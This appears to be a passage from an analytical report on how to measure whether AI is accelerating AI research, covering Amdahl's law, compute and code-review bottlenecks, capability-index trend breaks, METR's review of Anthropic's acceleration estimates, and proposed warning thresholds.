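Let a research cycle, from choosing a question to having an answer, take one unit of time. AI makes a share p of that time s times as fast, and the remaining share, 1 − p, doesn't change. The faster part now takes p/s, so the whole cycle takes (1 − p) + p/s. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

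speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that must run in sequence limit the gain from adding processors.

If AI makes half of the research cycle four times as fast, that half shrinks to an eighth of the original time. The whole cycle then takes five eighths of the original time, so research goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the other half would remain, so research could never go more than twice as fast. To double the pace with a fourfold speed-up, AI would have to speed up two thirds of the cycle. Those two thirds would shrink to a sixth of the original time, and adding the unchanged third gives half.

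| Share of the cycle that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 4 times as fast | If 10 times as fast | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 67% | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

Most of the speed-up comes after AI is already doing most of the work. If AI is ten times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 25% to 50% lifts the overall speed-up from 1.3 to 1.8, while going from 80% to 90% lifts it from 3.6 to 5.3. If the share grew by the same amount each month, research would speed up only slightly for a long time and then quickly, so extrapolating from the early months would underestimate the later speed-up.

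The formula uses the share of time that the AI-assisted work took before AI arrived. In the example with a 1.6-fold speed-up, that work took half of the original cycle but takes only 20% of the new, shorter one. Someone who put 20% into the formula would get a speed-up of about 1.2 instead.

Better models can raise both p and s. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction between AI getting more research done per unit of compute and a fall in the share of tasks that only people can do. The fall in that share can matter much more. If AI makes half of the research cycle four times faster, the whole cycle runs 1.6 times faster. Making that half instant raises the overall speed-up to 2, while extending the fourfold gain to 90% of the cycle raises it to 3.1.

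### When people reorganise the work

Amdahl's law assumes that every cycle needs the same tasks in the same proportions. Teams can change the proportions, so the gain may be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

Suppose a research cycle consists of five weeks of coding and analysis and five weeks of running experiments. With AI, the coding and analysis take 1.25 weeks, so the cycle takes 6.25 weeks. The team then does twice as much coding and analysis, looking for errors and simulating results before it runs anything. That takes 2.5 weeks, but if it cuts the experiments from five weeks to two, the cycle takes 4.5 weeks. Research is now 2.2 times as fast as it was without AI, which is above the supposed limit of 2, because AI has indirectly shortened the experiments even though it doesn't run them.

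A team of specialists can also gain less than the formula predicts. Suppose five programmers write code and five reviewers check it, all fully busy. If AI makes the programmers four times as fast, the reviewers still can't check any more code, so the team finishes no more work. If three of the programmers become reviewers, the team can finish 1.6 times as much. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a similar shift in which, even if some tasks still need people, researchers could spend much more time on them once AI does the rest.

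People may instead use the time they save to do more of whatever AI makes easy. If a researcher still spends half of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI makes four times as fast, she finishes work that would have taken 100 hours without AI (80 + 20). That is an uplift of 2.5, but it would be only 1.6 if she kept her original mix of tasks.

### Computing power for experiments

AI companies use a lot of computing power to test ideas. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, according to Cunningham and colleagues. "Experiments" here means any training that did not directly produce a public model. The estimate doesn't measure how long researchers waited for computing time. But if all of a company's chips are busy, its staff can't run twice as many experiments just because they write the code twice as fast.

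Better experiment design could still yield more information from each experiment, so it matters how far labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly a company's mix of two inputs responds to a change in their relative price. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits what the company can do. At 0, extra labour without extra compute adds nothing.

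Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies labour by ten while compute stays fixed. Total research effort doesn't grow if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0, but it grows 3.2-fold if the elasticity is 1 and 4.6-fold if it is 2.58.

The last value is one of two estimates by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. In their first model, the companies responded by using so much more compute per employee that the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

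Their second model counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, because some ideas may need testing at that scale. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity near 0 would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

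Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is right, and their data can't determine it. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch's estimate for the same company and year implies nine times as much as on training, though the two may define research compute differently. The elasticities would be unaffected if the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but not if the true ratio changed over time. This is a particular problem for the second model, where a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, which implies complements rather than substitutes.

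### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Forethought argues that a shortage of compute may not hold research back for long, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model as capable as GPT-3 on a laptop, each could run experiments of that size. AI could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop a run once the answer is clear, and shift research to methods that need less compute, such as better software around an existing model.

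Whitfill and Wu point out a problem with the first part of this argument, which is that companies also use better algorithms to build more capable models. If an algorithm doubles what a company gets from each chip, its research compute goes twice as far, but so does the compute it spends on its next model. An experiment at the scale of that model therefore still takes up the same share of the research budget.

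Limited compute slows research less if small experiments can predict the results of large ones. A company whose research compute equals its training compute can run one full-size experiment, or a thousand experiments at a thousandth of the size if those are just as informative. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI could ease this limit further only if it became better than people at learning from small experiments.

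Some improvements may not show up in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the algorithms used in the main phase of training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If an idea helps mainly at large scale, researchers might reject it after a small test. Forethought also concedes that its workarounds could make progress slower than it would be with plenty of compute, and considers the question open.

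### The length of a training run

A research finding improves a company's products and its researchers' AI tools only once it is part of a model. Training the most powerful models can take several months. Suppose a company spends six months on research and then three months training a model with the results. If AI halves the research time, the company produces a new model every six months instead of every nine, which is 1.5 times as fast rather than twice as fast.

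The loss is smaller if the company researches the next model while it trains the current one. New models can then arrive as fast as the research allows, but each finding still takes three months to have an effect. An outside observer would see the faster pace at least three months later.

Companies can choose shorter training runs. In Forethought's example, better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A company could use part of that gain to finish training three times as fast, and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. It could also improve existing models with short rounds of additional training or better software around them. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay a rapid acceleration but not prevent it, though it accepts that these alternatives might not be enough.

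### When people can't check all the work

Someone also has to decide whether the code and the results are right. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this stage at a software company that tried to raise its output with AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged.

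The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For their main estimates, He and colleagues used the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. They measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed.

Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide changes, the main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase. Most of that gain built up as developers used the tools more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet started gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically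 significant at the 5% level.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a public target. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, and the typical one was longer.

The company kept up mainly by changing how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the new code will be to maintain.

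The company let people do less review, so review didn't limit the number of merged changes. Teams elsewhere have found AI review less helpful. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests, from interviews, that a growing volume of code may lead developers to adopt AI review. Its correlational results don't support the idea that AI review then removes the difficulty of reviewing that code.

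### From written code to released software

Merged code is still some way from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at several stages of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

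| What the developer produced | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. If the two started out equally important and human effort stayed fixed, even unlimited AI output would raise a stage's output by only about 26%.

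Counting releases can miss real gains, since one release may contain more improvements than another. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

### Choosing what to try

Researchers lose some of the gain from faster tasks if they run out of good ideas before they run out of time. Suppose a team tests its ten most promising ideas each month and four of them work. AI lets it test 20, but the second ten are less promising and only two work. The team runs twice as many experiments but makes only 1.5 times as many findings. AI agents that work in parallel may also repeat each other's experiments, which would lower the gain further.

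AI may also be better at some kinds of improvement than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that are both necessary for training, only one of which AI helps improve. If each uses half the compute, perfecting that one can at most double overall efficiency. This is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of time. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less with a model's basic design. Progress could then speed up only until researchers have used up the easy improvements.

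### How far software firms resemble AI laboratories

The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software, and Demirer and colleagues relied mainly on public GitHub projects. AI laboratories have the same problem with review. Anthropic, for example, has said that human code review became a bottleneck there.

In other ways, a laboratory may turn more of its extra activity into output. Its researchers can use a finding without packaging it for customers or waiting for downloads, so the small rise in releases probably overstates the laboratory's loss. Code for a single experiment may also need less review than code that customers depend on for years. A study by He and colleagues found a gain of about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. If research code is mostly new, laboratories could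 benefit more than a typical firm. They also have access to stronger models.

But software developers rarely need thousands of chips to test a feature. A laboratory may have to wait for an expensive experiment and then decide whether the result is real, and neither study measures these delays. The two studies are good evidence that gains can shrink between writing code and finishing a product, but they can't show how much a laboratory's gains would shrink.

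### What a fourfold uplift could mean

Suppose the median of about 4x from Anthropic's staff survey accurately measured the speedup on tasks where people use AI. If those tasks took up half of the research cycle before AI, research would go 1.6 times as fast. If they took up 90%, it would go 3.1 times as fast. If every chip were already busy and nobody learned more from each experiment, research might not speed up at all.

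In Anthropic's example figures, reaching its acceleration threshold means tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. If that pace rises in proportion to the speed of the research cycle, making tasks four times as fast would be enough only if those tasks took up about 89% of the cycle. If AI speeds up less than two thirds of the cycle, no speedup of those tasks would be enough unless the company also reorganised its work.

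A low uplift doesn't rule out a large acceleration either, since a model could speed up research just by helping a team avoid failed experiments.

An uplift figure would be more informative if the company also reported how long each stage of a project takes and how long experiments wait for compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers expected little more progress from extra researchers alone, a higher uplift would probably add little progress too.

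The pace of research could change quickly if a bottleneck disappeared. Suppose AI makes half of the research cycle ten times as fast, and the other half is mostly waiting for large experiments. Researchers then find a way to get the same results from small experiments, which AI can run in a tenth of the time. AI now speeds up 90% of the original cycle, and the pace of research rises from 1.8 to 5.3 times the original pace. The speedup on AI-assisted tasks is still tenfold, so a trial or survey that measured only that speedup would show no change.

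## Reading acceleration from capability and efficiency trends

If a bottleneck in a laboratory's research disappeared, its models would improve faster even if staff did each task at the same speed. Model scores can therefore reveal an acceleration that trials and staff surveys would miss. An analyst fits a line to past scores, checks whether newer models rise above it, and then looks for the cause. But the scores change only after faster research has produced better models.

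### Fitting a line to model scores

No single benchmark can track progress for many years, because the best models eventually saturate it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. A model that gets full marks on the easy benchmarks can still raise its score by doing well on the hard ones.

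According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table shows four early records, and its last column compares each score with a line that starts at o1-mini and rises 14 points a year.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Points a year since the previous record | Points above the line |
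|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | | 0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 23 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 7 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 | 2.1 |

The long-run trend is steady, but the pace from one record to the next ranges from 7 to 55 points a year. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and every score has a margin of error. In December 2024, an observer could have concluded from o1's score that progress had sped up, but the next record was almost exactly on the trend line.

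Analysts also have to choose which type of curve to fit. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper, to four measures of capability. It compared the curves by cross-validation, fitting each one to part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest. It found strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line through the data since 2023 on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

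Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted these three measures best. On the ECI, models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. This pattern suggests that progress sped up once and then continued at the faster rate. If progress had been speeding itself up throughout, a curve that keeps getting steeper should have fitted better.

### The 2024 break and its causes

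To find a break, an analyst can fit two lines that meet at a chosen month, try each month in turn, and keep the one with the smallest errors. Epoch AI dates a break in the ECI to April 2024, after which the best score rose 90% faster. The pace went from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to its newsletter. The percentage is sensitive to the earlier pace, and Epoch warns that ECI values from before 2023 are highly uncertain. If the true pace before the break was 10 points a year, progress sped up by only 50%.

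The data behind this estimate include Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, so Epoch made the estimate at least 19 months after the break. Some of that delay may be because nobody had done the analysis sooner. But an observer in the summer of 2024 would have had only a few months of scores from after the break.

Epoch points to two developments around the same time, the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The timing matches only roughly, because the first reasoning models came out five months after April 2024. METR's time horizon has a similar break, rising 40% faster from October 2024, although a shortage of long tasks makes the horizon hard to measure. The two breaks are six months apart, so this method can date a change only loosely. Epoch also notes that its method assumes one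 abrupt break, whereas a real acceleration may be more gradual.

Neither proposed cause requires AI to have done any of the research. The rate of progress nearly doubled after researchers found a better way to train models. Anyone who treated a doubled slope as proof that AI was speeding up AI research would have come close to raising a false alarm in 2024.

A more basic objection is that a point on the ECI has no fixed meaning. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 120. If a different statistical model doubled the length of the scale above 110, they would score 100, 110 and 130, and progress would appear to have doubled in the second year. The post adds that benchmarks partly depend on the models themselves, since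 people design new tests around what current models can and can't do. This makes a change in slope harder to interpret, though a similar change in several independent measures would be more convincing.

### How long a faster pace takes to show

Some delay is unavoidable even with a perfect scale. Suppose the trend is 15 points a year, and an analyst declares an acceleration once the best model is 4 points above the old line. The 4 points are an illustrative allowance for error. The waiting time is then

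delay in years = 4 ÷ (15 × (new pace ÷ old pace − 1))

| New pace, as a multiple of the old | Extra points a year | Time until the excess reaches 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 6.4 months |
| 2 | 15 | 3.2 months |
| 3 | 30 | 1.6 months |

Small accelerations would give the earliest warning, but they take the longest to detect. Lowering the requirement from 4 points to 2 would halve every delay, but o1 would then have set off an alarm in December 2024. Even 4 points may be too few, because Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. That is almost 7 points, or more than five months of progress at this rate.

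The table assumes that the pace changes overnight. If it instead rises linearly to twice the old level over a year, the excess takes almost nine months to reach 4 points, and by then the pace is already 1.7 times the old one.

Research findings also take time to reach a released model. Suppose a company collects findings for three months, trains a model with them for three months, and tests it for two months before release, with a new round of research starting every three months. AI then doubles the pace of research. The first model to benefit comes out eight months later and is 3.75 points above the old line, just short of the analyst's requirement. The next comes out after 11 months and is 7.5 points above it, so the analyst detects the doubling after 11 months instead of three. If research had become only 20% faster, detection would have taken almost two years.

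The company's own staff can score each model as soon as training ends, which saves two months in this example and can save more in practice. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had not released any of them when METR published its findings on 5 November, so people outside the company were at least three months behind on the oldest.

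### Anthropic's test of its own models

Anthropic runs this kind of trend test on its own version of the ECI, which METR calls the AECI. Anthropic fits a straight line to the scores of the models that set a new company record and compares the slope for recent models with the earlier slope.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year, based on only eight models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it.

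Such a jump could be a one-off improvement, after which the pace returns to normal, or the result of five months at double the usual pace. Six more months of data would distinguish the two. After a one-off improvement, the newest record would still be 5.8 points above the line. If the pace had stayed doubled, it would be about 12.6 points above.

Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the comparison of slopes because it was weaker than Mythos Preview. A company can release a mid-range model that is on the old trend while its best models are improving much faster. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the line, which does not rule out that Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research, though some readers took it as evidence against a speedup.

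The same problem limits what outsiders could learn from Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026 and was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI and was not close to being able to replace its research staff. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are saturated, so the company relies on general impressions.

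#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

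The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so a test with a cut-off at exactly 2 can give either result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months after that date.

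The estimates in Anthropic's system cards also moved towards two. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, which does not rule out a doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, Infobae reports. METR said its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. If METR is right that the faster pace began around October 2025, a year passed before anyone published an estimate this close to a doubling.

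The acceleration surprised people who followed the subject closely. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

#### One company and the whole field

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A company can also improve faster than the field for a while by catching up with the leader.

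Epoch's trend line for the best model from any developer was still straight in September 2026. That does not contradict METR's finding for Anthropic, because Epoch's line includes only released models.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline period. If the best ECI score began to rise by 28 points a year, that would be 1.9 times the pace since April 2024 but 3.5 times the pace before then. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of that period falls after Epoch's April 2024 break, so the earlier speedup explains little of METR's result.

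### Separating AI's contribution from other causes

A steeper slope shows that something has changed, but the analyst still has to find out what. One way is to check which inputs began to grow faster when the slope steepened. Training compute that triples every year adds the same amount to the slope each year, so it can't explain a speedup unless it starts growing more than threefold a year. METR was able to rule out faster compute growth because it had Anthropic's data on training compute.

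Another way to check whether AI caused an acceleration is to trace each improvement to the people who made it. Anthropic interviewed the staff behind the gains in Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. It therefore did not treat the jump as an acceleration caused by AI.

Interviews of this kind can miss an indirect effect. Suppose a researcher gets an idea from the results of ten experiments. AI wrote the code for all ten, so she has the idea in March instead of June. She could truthfully say she came up with it without AI's help, even though AI brought it forward by three months. As AI helps with more of the routine work, it will speed up a larger share of discoveries in this way, and staff will find it harder to judge by how much.

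METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is for October 2026, and METR thinks AI's share was smaller in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double. With METR's higher figure of 3 instead of 1.9, the same calculation gives 2.1.

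Anthropic's policy calls for comparing the current pace with both the past pace and the pace expected without AI. METR's central figures are close to a doubling on the first comparison and well short of one on the second. However, a doubling that Anthropic expects also counts under the policy, and the 80% is a guess. Reasonable people could disagree, using the same numbers, about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

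### Algorithmic efficiency

AI research should most directly affect algorithmic efficiency, the part of progress that does not come from using more training compute. Tracking efficiency would therefore exclude growth in training compute as a competing cause of acceleration. It would also measure progress in a clearer unit than an ECI point.

Analysts usually have to calculate algorithmic progress as the part of a capability gain that growth in compute doesn't explain. They estimate how much more compute the old algorithms would have needed to match a new model, then divide by the actual growth in compute. An error in either figure carries over into the result.

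Suppose the best ECI score rises by 15 points in a year while training compute triples. If doubling compute with unchanged algorithms adds 5 points, the rise equals three doublings, or an eightfold increase in effective compute. Since actual compute only tripled, algorithmic efficiency rose about 2.7-fold (8 ÷ 3). If a doubling adds only 3 points, the rise equals five doublings, or a 32-fold increase in effective compute, and efficiency rose almost 11-fold. The estimate of algorithmic progress therefore changes greatly with modest changes in the assumed effect of compute. Outsiders usually have to guess the growth in compute as well.

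Analysts can avoid the ECI by choosing a fixed performance target. Cunningham and colleagues use the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut that time by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. But a seven-year average is badly suited to detecting a recent change. If efficiency had grown 2.4-fold a year for six years and then 3.7-fold in the last, the average would be almost the same. GPT-2 is also so weak by current standards that efficiency gains in reaching its level may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

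#### When the gain depends on size

An algorithm may save a larger share of the compute in a large model than in a small one. This would explain why the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for efficiency gains in the main phase of training is about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over three years, those rates would compound to 3.4-fold and almost 16-fold. Both could be correct, because no single figure for algorithmic efficiency applies at every model size.

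When an algorithm saves more compute at larger scales, buying hardware can also look like a research advance. For example, a company might adopt an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a small model and saves a further factor of two for every tenfold increase in training compute, then make no further algorithmic improvements. If the company's training compute grows tenfold every two years, its measured algorithmic efficiency still doubles every two years. If compute then starts growing tenfold every year, efficiency doubles every year, and an analyst might credit AI with an acceleration that came entirely from buying chips.

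The opposite error is also possible. If compute grew more slowly, measured efficiency gains would slow too, which could hide a real contribution from AI. Testing old and new algorithms at several fixed sizes would separate the two effects, but tests at the largest sizes are expensive.

Much of the older research measured algorithmic efficiency by how well a model predicts text, which leaves out most of the gain from reasoning training and other later stages. A company's progress in those stages could speed up sharply while its efficiency at predicting text grew at the usual rate.

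Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies as one of the biggest unknowns in judging whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. METR had historical data on this growth at Anthropic, covering both the main phase of training and reinforcement learning, but the public can't check what the data showed because of Anthropic's redactions.

### A doubling as the warning for a tripling

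A company could use a smaller acceleration as a warning of a larger one. In a self-described rough research note, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) proposes treating AI as dangerous once it could triple the pace of a company's software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. Software progress includes better training algorithms, prompts, fine-tuning and agent software. If a company used to halve its training compute requirements every year, tripling that pace would mean halving them every four months, an eightfold reduction in a year. Davidson thinks this would probably require AI that can automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks.

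His warning sign is a doubled pace. It has two conditions:

- the company makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020 to 2023 rate, in 18 months or less
- the faster pace is plausibly due to AI

Davidson chose a long period so that a lucky few months would be less likely to trigger the warning. If AI is highly likely to be the cause, he would accept one year's worth of progress in six months as the warning sign. Companies would measure their progress every two months. If they saw the warning sign, they would pause development unless they already had strong protections, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the model. If the pace doubled for unclear reasons, they would also pause temporarily while they looked for the cause.

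The amount of notice depends on how quickly the pace rises. The table assumes that the pace rises evenly from the old level to three times that level and then stays there, and that the company measures it continuously.

| Time the pace takes to triple | Warning after three years' progress in 18 months | Warning after one year's progress in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 9 months before the pace triples | 15 months before |
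| 18 months | At the moment it triples | 6 months before |
| One year | 3 months after | 3 months before |
| Immediately | 9 months after | 3 months after |

With the longer period, the warning is useful only if the pace takes more than a year and a half to triple. The shorter period gives the warning six months earlier in every row, but acting on it requires more confidence about the cause, which is hard to establish early. Any delay between a finding and a model that uses it would shorten the notice further.

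Davidson recognises that the warning fails if progress speeds up suddenly, and proposes a second one based on what AI can do. A company might test whether a model can complete ten AI research tasks on its own. If the model can't complete five of them, the company could argue that a sudden tripling of the pace of research is very unlikely. The test only has to make it very implausible that a model could fail and still triple the pace; it doesn't have to measure how much the model would speed up research. Davidson expects companies to start with easy tasks and replace them with harder ones as models get close to passing. Once a test is saturated, as thezvi says of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, it can no longer provide this reassurance.

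If a model passes but the company doubts it would speed up research much, Davidson suggests giving it to a few employees and measuring the effect with a randomised trial and a survey. If the company decided to go ahead, it would then review the decision monthly for six months.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of how likely a tripling is. It reports the views of eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general.

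The study defines a threefold acceleration as a two-year period, before 2029, in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew ninefold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow 729-fold a year (9 × 9 × 9) to meet this definition. Growth can come from more physical compute as well as better algorithms, so the definition does not require AI to be the cause.

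The study counted two models as equally capable if an imaginary panel of experts, using benchmarks and other tests, would judge them to have equal economic value. It did not measure capability by how well models predict text, because that misses the gains from reasoning. The team that built the earlier model would also get about three months to adapt its methods to more compute, since otherwise the old algorithms would look worse than they were.

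The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster and that improvements made after the main phase of training were the most likely to speed up.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI systems reached certain levels on research tasks. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Neither group thought that beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would be very informative, partly because many participants already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

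With only 18 participants, one or two changed answers could shift these medians a lot. Answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR saw signs that some participants had understood the definitions differently. The forecasts also predate the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic. For the definition to be met by 2029, the two-year period has to begin by the start of 2027. If the pace was then already double the 2018 to 2024 pace and rose steadily, it would have to reach four times the 2018 to 2024 pace by the end of 2028 to average three times over the two years.

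## Estimating how strongly AI feeds back into AI research

An analyst could try to measure the feedback without waiting for model scores to rise faster, by asking whether each gain in AI capability speeds up research enough to make the next gain larger. If it does, progress will keep accelerating even if an AI company adds no staff or computing power. Otherwise, the effect of each gain fades, and progress slows unless the company keeps adding both.

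Feedback can become this strong while model scores still follow their old trend, so a good estimate of the feedback could give earlier warning than the scores. Two papers from 2026 state the condition mathematically. Cunningham and colleagues use quantities that economists can try to estimate. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also accounts for how long an improvement takes to lead to better research tools.

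### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The acceleration of AI progress is self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help with further research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort.

Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input, such as a company's algorithmic efficiency, rises by 1% and the others stay the same.

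1. The company's models become more capable. The size of this effect is the capability response.
2. More capable models add to the company's total research effort, which combines the work of people and AI with the compute used for experiments. The size of this effect is the research response.
3. Each extra 1% of research effort makes efficiency grow b% faster.
4. Because the easiest improvements are gone, the 1% gain in efficiency also makes further growth h% slower.

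Growth speeds up if the boost is larger than the drag, or b × research response × capability response > h. Dividing both sides by h gives the condition:

(b ÷ h) × research response × capability response > 1

The ratio b ÷ h is the return to research. Suppose b and h are both 0.5. If the 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.8% to research effort, the boost to growth is 0.4% and the drag is 0.5%, so growth slows. If the gain adds 1.2%, the boost is 0.6% and growth speeds up.

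Analysts can estimate the return to research without knowing b and h separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the boost and the drag must have cancelled out, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This shortcut works only while growth is steady, so it becomes less reliable once an acceleration begins.

### Putting numbers into the condition

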